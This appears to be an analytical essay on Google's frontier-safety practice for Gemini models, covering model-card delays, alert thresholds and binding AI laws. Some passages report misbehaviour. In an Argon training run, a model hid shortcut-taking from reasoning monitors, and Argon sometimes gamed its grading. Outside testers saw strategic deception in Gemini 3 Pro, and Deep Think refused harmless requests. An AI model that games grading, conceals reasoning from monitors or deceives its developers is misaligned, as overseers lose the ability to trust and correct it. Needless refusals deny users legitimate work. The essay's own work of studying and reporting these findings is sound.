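Since early 2025, Google has made most of these decisions about models that people were waiting for or already using. The evidence of how it made them is mainly in its model cards and safety reports, which it has published unevenly. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than ninety pages long, but Google has twice launched a flagship model and left it without a model card for at least three weeks.

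### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release, partly through assurance evaluations, which people outside the development team carry out, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had published neither. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) contrasted their absence with Google's promises to the US government and at the Seoul summit to disclose what its models can and cannot do.

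Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and a series of separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it kept the promise of a technical report in the introduction but dropped the promise of separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

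An AI governance expert called the April card "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. The expert also worried that Google's plan to publish a fuller report only "once per model family" might mean it stops releasing separate results for versions with extra training, such as ones for coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the original model.

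The delay was especially important because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model Google found to have reached the alert threshold for its main cyber CCL. If Google knew this in March, it launched the model without publishing the finding outsiders would most have wanted. If it found out later, it released the model to the public before understanding its cyber abilities. The most charitable explanation is that the March version was below the threshold and a later version crossed it.

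*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul by releasing the model without key safety information. Google did release the model without that information, but whether this was a breach is more arguable, because Google published the information eventually and the Seoul commitments set no deadline in days. Still, a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to use a model or object to its release, and they needed it in March, when Google released the model.

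### What the word "experimental" did

Google replied that the March release was experimental, and a footnote in the updated card lists it as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". This reply has some merit, because a company can learn a lot by letting people try an unfinished model, and a card for a version that will change within weeks soon goes out of date. But someone planning a cyber attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, so the label has no bearing on the dangers that the framework covers.

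Google's description of some models as "experimental" had more practical effect than its description of the first two versions of its framework as "exploratory". It used a model's experimental status as a reason for not having published a card, but did not use the framework's exploratory status as a reason to skip a step. In at least one case, the postponement of a card seems to have become permanent. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only".

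The "experimental" label could also have affected how the framework applied. Version 2.0, then in force, required an internal body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model at a misuse CCL. An experimental release is arguably not a general one, so on a literal reading Google could have released such a model to the public as experimental before anyone approved its safety case. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the cyber CCL, so the question didn't arise. Six months later, version 3.0 extended the review to every external release.

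Other companies also used labels this way. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google had a harder decision to make about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of 2.5 that works on several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. It ran its full set of tests because the model was so different from 2.5 Pro. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), Google reported that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold, but that it needed more study to say whether the model had reached the CCL.

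Google released the model without settling the question. It added safeguards in the model and in the systems around it, monitored for misuse, closed abusive accounts, and had testers attack these defences. It also wrote an internal safety case. Google's security already met RAND level 2, which version 2.0 of the framework recommended for a model at the CBRN CCL.

This was more than the framework required. Version 2.0 required a response plan for a model that crossed an alert threshold, and a safety case only for a model that reached a CCL. Google treated an uncertain case much as it would have treated a confirmed one, which is what a cautious developer should do. It could have been even more cautious by finishing the study before the release.

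Whether the release was a good decision depends mostly on how well the safeguards worked, and Google did not publish most of the evidence for that. It said it was withholding details of its threat models to prevent misuse, which is a good reason because they might help an attacker. But it could have published some parts of the safety case without helping anyone cause harm, such as who reviewed it and what result would have led them to reject the release. Users were also worse off in one way, because Deep Think scored 9.9% worse than 2.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe. Google attributed the drop to the model refusing harmless requests.

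The card is more specific than the framework about who decided. Google wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the test data and "made release decisions". Seven weeks later, Google removed the council's name from the framework.

Google answered the open question that November with one sentence in its Gemini 3 Pro report, stating that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". If that's right, the alarm was false and the precautions had little downside. Outsiders can't check this because Google didn't provide the analysis.

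### Gemini 3 Pro and the two alert thresholds

In the same report, Google DeepMind says that if the evidence doesn't allow it to rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. The rule is good because it makes uncertainty a reason for more protection. But Google doesn't say how confident it has to be to rule out a CCL. Suppose its specialists think there is a 10% chance that a model has reached the CCL. The model gets the mitigations if ruling it out requires a chance below 5%, but not if a chance below 20% is enough.

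Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL. The model met the alert threshold for cyber, as its two predecessors had, but the test scores had changed a great deal in the meantime. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro were tested on challenges based on cyber research by Rodriguez and colleagues, with the same numbers of easy, medium and hard challenges as in Gemini 2.0 Flash's test.

| Model | Easy (8) | Medium (28) | Hard (12) | New, harder set (13) |
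|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 1 | Not yet in use |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 6 | 17 | 4 | Not yet in use |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | 11 | 0 |

Google may have run the rounds under different conditions, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, within a year its models went from solving almost none of the hard challenges to solving almost all of them. Google responded by adding the new set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of those challenges from start to finish. The conclusion that the model was below the CCL then depended heavily on the new set, and an outsider can't tell from the scores how many of its thirteen challenges a model would have to solve to change that conclusion.

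Google had weaker evidence linking test scores to harm. Its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two experts per attack to estimate what each phase cost. They then used the test results to judge how much a model would lower those costs. Two months earlier, Google had removed the tenfold cost reduction from the cyber threshold in version 3.0 of the framework, so its staff were still estimating cost reductions but no longer had a published figure to compare them with.

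In February 2026, Google reported another increase in cyber ability in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The model again reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN in August 2025, but in November Google found that Gemini 3 Pro, a generally stronger model, had not. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one outside biology benchmark and about the same on another. Google's experts found that its answers lacked the detail and novelty that attackers with modest resources would need. But Google also pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, released between the two assessments, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

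That may be a fair description of the new threshold, since Deep Think had turned out to be a false alarm. But the sequence also looks convenient. Google couldn't answer a question about one model, rewrote the threshold within two months, and then its next major model passed comfortably. Google could have removed most of the suspicion by saying whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert.

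It counts in Google's favour that it kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro even though the result no longer required them, and that the alert threshold was still within reach, since Gemini 3.7 Flash crossed it in August 2026. In that model's card, Google DeepMind wrote that it had recently strengthened its mitigations "across Frontier Safety".

### What outside testers contributed

Google brought in specialist groups to test Gemini 3 Pro and let them choose their own methods. The chemical and biological testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less. The radiological and nuclear testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Google reported that these findings agreed with its internal results.

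External testers assessed an earlier version of the model. Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable, ran some limited extra CBRN tests, and found no reason to repeat the full assessment. This was probably right, but it means that how much the external results applied to the final version depended on Google's own judgement of what counts as a material difference.

Google did not name the testers in the report, though it has named several of its outside partners elsewhere. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, saw no reason to leave the names out. He argued that named testers could confirm the basic facts at the time of release, even if their full reports took longer. Google could name the testers without revealing anything about its threat models.

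Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial, co-funded and coordinated by the Frontier Model Forum, to find out whether language models help novices with practical work in a real laboratory. Some participants had models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control group had only the internet. Google treated the preliminary results as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give attackers enough help to reach the CCL. The evidence is indirect because the trial involved an older model, but it addresses how far a model's good advice leads to success in the laboratory, which written tests can't measure.

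Outsiders can also examine Google's arguments if it publishes them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a public argument by Google DeepMind that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. They warned that developers who write their own safety cases are subject to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. Using an established method for assessing such arguments, they found new concerns that "materially affect the scope" of Google DeepMind's case.

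Google deserves some credit for publishing the argument, since the reviewers could not have found these problems otherwise. Nobody has been able to check the Deep Think safety case in the same way. That case needed a second opinion more, because it supported the release of a model that might have been at a CCL.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it for Google in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". The first users were a selected group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they got the model without its usual guardrails. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers, and Google published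 its safety and security report the same day.

The defenders therefore had something close to the unprotected model that a CCL describes, and the main safeguard in their case was Google's choice of who got access. There are good reasons to take that risk. According to Google, Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use, and defenders who get a strong model first have some time to repair such flaws before attackers can look for them. But the arrangement depends on how well Google vets people and whether those people keep their access secure.

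Google had taken a similar approach to biology that summer. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that Google was widening access to its models for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, and counted this as "low-risk" under the framework. Google said it had formed more than 15 partnerships in this field over the previous year. The "low-risk" category has no maximum size, so Google could stretch the term further with each new group of partners.

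The safeguards section of the Argon report covers cyber and CBRN, the domains in which earlier Gemini models had crossed alert thresholds, but not manipulation. In both domains, Google DeepMind assessed how much its safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. Google gave vetted users access first and tested safeguards before wider release, which is what the "cannot rule out" rule would lead it to do. This is also consistent with Argon having only crossed an alert threshold, since Google deployed cyber mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro on that basis.

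Google was more open than usual about misalignment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

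The accident shows how a developer can make a model harder to monitor without meaning to. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have shown a large improvement that was mostly concealment. Until April 2026, the framework had a threshold for models that Google could no longer monitor in this way, and the accident is a reason to restore that threshold.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google launched its next flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). It again limited access to selected users. On 23 November, Google's index of model cards listed Argon but not Carbon. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the company's site for a "comprehensive list" of cards, so Carbon probably didn't have one. The index didn't list Gemini 4 Neon either, but Neon had been out for only five days.

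| Model | Launch | First model card or safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected users | 13 October 2026, with the general release | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, to selected users | None by 23 November 2026 | At least 26 days |

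By this measure, Carbon went undocumented for longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that led 60 lawmakers to complain. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Google limited Carbon to a few hundred vetted professionals, who pose a much smaller risk than the general public.

Still, Google seems to be following much the same practice as in 2025, when it treated a limited or unfinished release as not yet requiring a card. Limiting a model to "selected users" is a better reason to delay the card than calling it "experimental", because it restricts who can do harm with the model. But the expert who criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro card had worried about this kind of model, one with special strength in cybersecurity and no separate results.

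Outsiders can't tell whether the framework required a full assessment of Carbon, because that depends partly on whether Carbon was a new model or a further-trained version of Argon and whether Google classed the release as low-risk. Google could have answered both questions in a one-page card.

### Fuller reports, more safeguards, few delays

Google's reporting on its main releases has become much fuller. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's account of biological and chemical testing for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. In April 2025, Google had said that a separate report was "coming soon", and it published a similar one seven months later, for Gemini 3 Pro. By October 2026, Google was reporting on outside testing in each misuse domain, deliberate underperformance by models,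 and the assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks.

How much Google reports has depended more on the importance of the launch than on the seriousness of the findings. After version 3.1 of the framework came out, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page offered one full report, on Gemini 3 Pro, which had crossed one alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash crossed the CBRN threshold and got a model card, which referred readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's limitations. A better rule would be to publish a full report whenever a model crosses an alert threshold for the first time in a domain, however minor the product.

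When uncertain, Google has mostly added safeguards, as it did with Deep Think, and has seldom delayed release. The exceptions are Argon and Carbon, which Google gave to selected users while holding back general release. This suggests that Google now sees gradually widening access as an option between full release and none. Staged access works well against misuse because few potential attackers have access at first. It does much less about misalignment, since a model could act against its developers while only a hundred trusted engineers are using it, or before any outsider has access.

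Google has not attributed any revision of the framework to a particular model's results. Two revisions were plausibly responses to such results, and they changed the framework in opposite directions. Google redefined the CBRN threshold in version 3.0, seven weeks after Deep Think's unresolved CBRN result, and the new definition contributed to a more reassuring result for the next model. Google attached acceptance conditions to the stealth and awareness threshold in version 3.1, five months after outside testers saw strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro.

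The second case is the better candidate for learning, because the finding exposed a gap and the revision filled it in a way that somewhat limited Google's freedom. The first could be learning too, since Google says its later analysis showed that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, and if the old alert went off too early, Google had reason to recalibrate it. The framework and the model reports contain almost enough information to tell, but they don't include the analysis of Deep Think, which Google has presumably already written.

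## What binding law does to a framework presented as research

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, one day before the European Union's rules for the most advanced AI models took effect. Until then, Google was accountable for its framework only to its own reviewers and the public. California has required large AI developers to follow their published frameworks since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

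| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Duty regarding the framework | Publish it and comply with it | Implement it and give regulators an unredacted copy | Publish it "in detail" and comply with it |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General, with rules from an office in the Department of Financial Services |
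| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and internal governance. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the revised framework and a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company also violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework.

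Lawmakers left the content of the framework to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that earlier drafts let the Attorney General update key definitions, but under the final version a state department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

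SB 53 is also narrower than Google's framework. It concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Several of the dangers in Google's framework fall partly or wholly outside this definition. However, the law sets numerical thresholds for severity, which Google's framework does not.

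| Google's domain | Within California's definition? | On the EU code's list of specified risks? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes, if the model gives expert-level assistance | Yes |
| Cyber | Only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No, apart from crimes such as fraud that the model commits without oversight | Yes |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Yes for a model that evades control, no for faster AI research as such | Yes for loss of control |

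Google's cyber CCL mainly concerns help for human attackers, and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover cyberattacks that a person directs. Google could therefore argue that its duty to comply with its framework doesn't extend to the cyber CCL. The Attorney General could reply that the duty covers the whole published document. The statute slightly favors Google's reading, because it defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

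The law's incident rules have a similar gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

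SB 53 bears on Google's missing model cards. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Google had not published a card for Gemini 4 Carbon weeks after selected users got the model, but that doesn't prove a breach. Google may have published the summary elsewhere, or it could argue that the selected users were mainly evaluating the model, which the law doesn't count as deployment. But it could not argue that Carbon was exempt because it is a further-trained version of Argon or because the release was small, since the law has no general exception for either.

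### The EU code that Google signed

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can choose other methods, and gives the timetable under which the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year after the duties began. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk".

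Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it is now a signatory. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, feared that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe (Euronews, 2025). He objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two complaints bear on safety reviews, since a regulator can't check a safety case without causing some delay or seeing confidential information.

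The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more demanding about what a framework contains than SB 53 is. Signatories agree to:

- define measurable risk tiers and justify why their use keeps risk acceptable
- estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far
- describe how they allocate responsibility for assessing and mitigating risk
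- record how and why they changed the framework, with each new version
- assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, including any instances where they did not
- give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming a framework or an update

They also agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add mitigations and assess it again. This commitment is close to the hold clause in version 1.0 of Google's framework. Google had already agreed to something similar in Europe when it deleted what remained of that clause in September 2025.

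Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so a fine of 3% would come to about $10.5 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is about $1 million.

### New York and the federal challenge

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences.

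One of those differences is how vaguely the laws are worded. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" ten topics, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" the same ten. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's new office can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements, including requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

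The federal government has tried to stop such laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding federal legislation would displace SB 53, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026. States have continued to legislate. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a new proposal to slow down AI development, backed by California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53.

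### Which document counts as Google's framework

In version 3.1, Google does not give any of these laws as the reason for a rule. It cites Anthropic's web page on SB 53 in a footnote, but only as part of the wider discussion that informed the framework.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, that covers cyber attacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document. Google doesn't appear to have done the same, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes that. The Frontier Safety Framework is therefore almost certainly the document Google relies on in California, and probably the basis of what it gives the AI Office.

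Having one document is easier for readers, who don't have to work out which of two texts governs a release. But every sentence Google adds about catastrophic risk may become a legal duty, which gives it a reason to be cautious throughout. A company with two documents can limit that caution to its legal text and be more ambitious in the other.

Publishing a second document wouldn't let a company write whatever it likes, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Google may also have given the AI Office a fuller text than the public one. Version 3.1 has no forecast of when models will reach the next tier, and its governance section doesn't identify who is responsible for what, although the code calls for both. If Google didn't supply these privately, its framework falls short of the code it signed.

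### Signs of the law in the wording

Several phrases in the last two versions closely resemble the legal texts.

| Legal text | Google's framework |
|---|---|
| EU code: reassess on "reasonable grounds to believe" that adequacy or adherence "has been or will be materially undermined" | Versions 3.0 and 3.1: review sooner on "reasonable grounds to believe" that either "has been materially undermined" |
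| EU code: allow for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | Versions 3.0 and 3.1: consider the chance of "our mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |
| EU code: "systemic risk" | Version 3.0: "management of systemic risk". Version 3.1: "significant and severe risk" |
| SB 53: "review and, as appropriate, update" the framework at least once a year | Version 3.0: "updated at least once a year". Version 3.1: "reviewed at least once a year" |
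| SB 53: secure weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" | Version 3.0: prevent exfiltration. Version 3.1: prevent "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" |
| SB 53: governance practices "to ensure implementation" | Version 3.1: a governance structure "designed to ensure the robust implementation" of the framework |

Google hasn't said that any of this wording comes from the law, so the connection is an inference. It is strongest for the clause on adequacy and adherence, because the match is nearly word for word and Google introduced the clause ten weeks after the EU published its code. Harmful manipulation, one of the code's four specified risks, also became a domain in version 3.0. In places, the code could instead have drawn on company frameworks, since AI companies had published frameworks before it existed and commented on its drafts. Google may have dropped "systemic"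 in version 3.1 only because it needed a phrase to cover its new lower tier.

If the inference is right, Google made some of its revisions to comply with the law rather than because of what it had learned. The change from "updated" to "reviewed", which looked like a small retreat, brings the framework down to California's legal minimum. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is also consistent with the inference. Google called it a "Safety & Security Report" and included a section on "Loss of Control". The code requires a "Safety and Security Model Report" and uses the same name for that risk.

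Revising the framework to comply with the law conflicts with presenting it as a research document that changes only in response to new findings. Compliance is no worse a motive than learning, but readers would understand the revisions better if Google named the laws it had in mind.

### Whether "we may change our approach" still protects Google

Google DeepMind still writes in version 3.1 that it "may change our approach over time". SB 53 allows revisions even without that sentence, and the sentence doesn't excuse Google from following the current version. A duty to comply with a framework would have no effect if a company could depart from it whenever its approach changed.

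The 30-day rule lets a company adopt a change to its framework before publishing it. Suppose Google internally relaxes a rule for CBRN releases on 1 March, releases a model under the new rule on 2 March, and publishes the new text with a justification on 30 March. Google has met the deadline, but the statute doesn't settle whether on 2 March it had to comply with the text it had published or the text it had adopted. The better reading is that the published text applies, because outsiders can't check compliance with a document they haven't seen.

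The duty to justify changes should weaken Google's habit of explaining only its improvements. Version 3.1 was the first revision after SB 53 took effect, but Google gave no reason in the framework or its announcement for four of the main changes, including the removal of the threshold for a model that defeats monitoring. Google could say that this threshold was only illustrative, so removing it changed no protocol and was not material. That may well work as a legal argument, but it is much less convincing as a reason not to explain the removal.

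### Whether vague wording lowers the risk of a fine

SB 53 does not distinguish between "committing" to a procedure and describing it. If Google describes a step as part of its protocols and then skips it, it may have broken the law, provided the text is definite enough for someone to show a breach.

| What Google wrote in version 3.1 | What would clearly break it | How hard this would be to prove |
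|---|---|---|
| It assesses a new model before the first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases | A broad release with no assessment | Fairly easy, from Google's records |
| Releases of models at a threshold happen only after an internal review | A release with no review | Fairly easy, from Google's records |
| The residual risk must be acceptable | A finding that no reasonable reviewer could have made | Very hard |
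| Security must reach the recommended level, or Google must judge it adequate | Never judging the security at all | Hard, since almost any assessment would do |
| Safeguards "may include" user verification | Nothing | Impossible |

The law has turned Google's procedures into enforceable duties, but Google remains nearly as free as before to make its own judgements about danger. The change matters because staff under commercial pressure might otherwise skip a review.

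Binding law also rewards vagueness, which gives companies an obvious reason to remove dates and numbers from their next frameworks. If SB 53 had been in force when Anthropic finished its tests three days late, the delay could have counted as a violation, though the fine depends on severity and would surely have been small. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google promised only to test "regularly", so the same delay would not have been a violation.

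The size of California's fines limits this incentive, since $1 million means little to Google. But a finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would be embarrassing and might help people suing it on other grounds. Cautious lawyers would probably worry more about that than the fine.

Vague promises do not protect Google from the rule on misleading statements, but its admission that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" makes it harder for anyone to claim that the framework misled them. The more confident claims on its public web page are easier to challenge as misleading. If the law has any effect here, it should make the web page more cautious, like the framework.

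SB 53's weak point is verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may matter most, because staff responsible for managing critical safety risks would know whether a review took place, and SB 53 protects them if they report a violation. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law more favourably, as one that trusts companies to design their own practices while empowering government to verify their claims. In the statute's text, however, the provisions that leave companies to design their own practices are considerably more developed than those for verifying their claims.

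### Whether regulators will demand precision

Vagueness may also be a legal risk. Nobody can show that Google crossed a threshold that can't be measured, but the EU code requires measurable tiers, so such a threshold may itself fall short of the code. Google's threshold of "additional expected harm at severe scale" would be hard to defend without a figure for "severe". Signatories also accept that regulators will read the code in light of its purpose, and that the precautionary principle matters where scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment. Google keeps its rules provisional because the science is immature, but under the code that immaturity is a reason for care.

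The code is also stricter than Google about when other companies' models can justify weaker security. It exempts a model from the security commitment only if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. Google allows itself to match the weaker security that other companies apply to similar models, even if they keep their weights private.

New York could press Google for more precision from January 2027. Google's next yearly review is due by April, so the next version of its framework will probably be the first that has to describe its governance "in detail". The governance section of version 3.1 would meet that requirement poorly.

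This pressure has limits. The code contains many vague terms, such as "appropriate", and a company can leave it and try to comply with the AI Act by other means. New York's office may decide not to write demanding rules. Regulators can also get precise information without the public seeing it. The AI Office is entitled to Google's unredacted framework and its full justification for each release, while signatories to the code need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. Google could give the AI Office measurable thresholds and the names of its reviewers without changing the public version.
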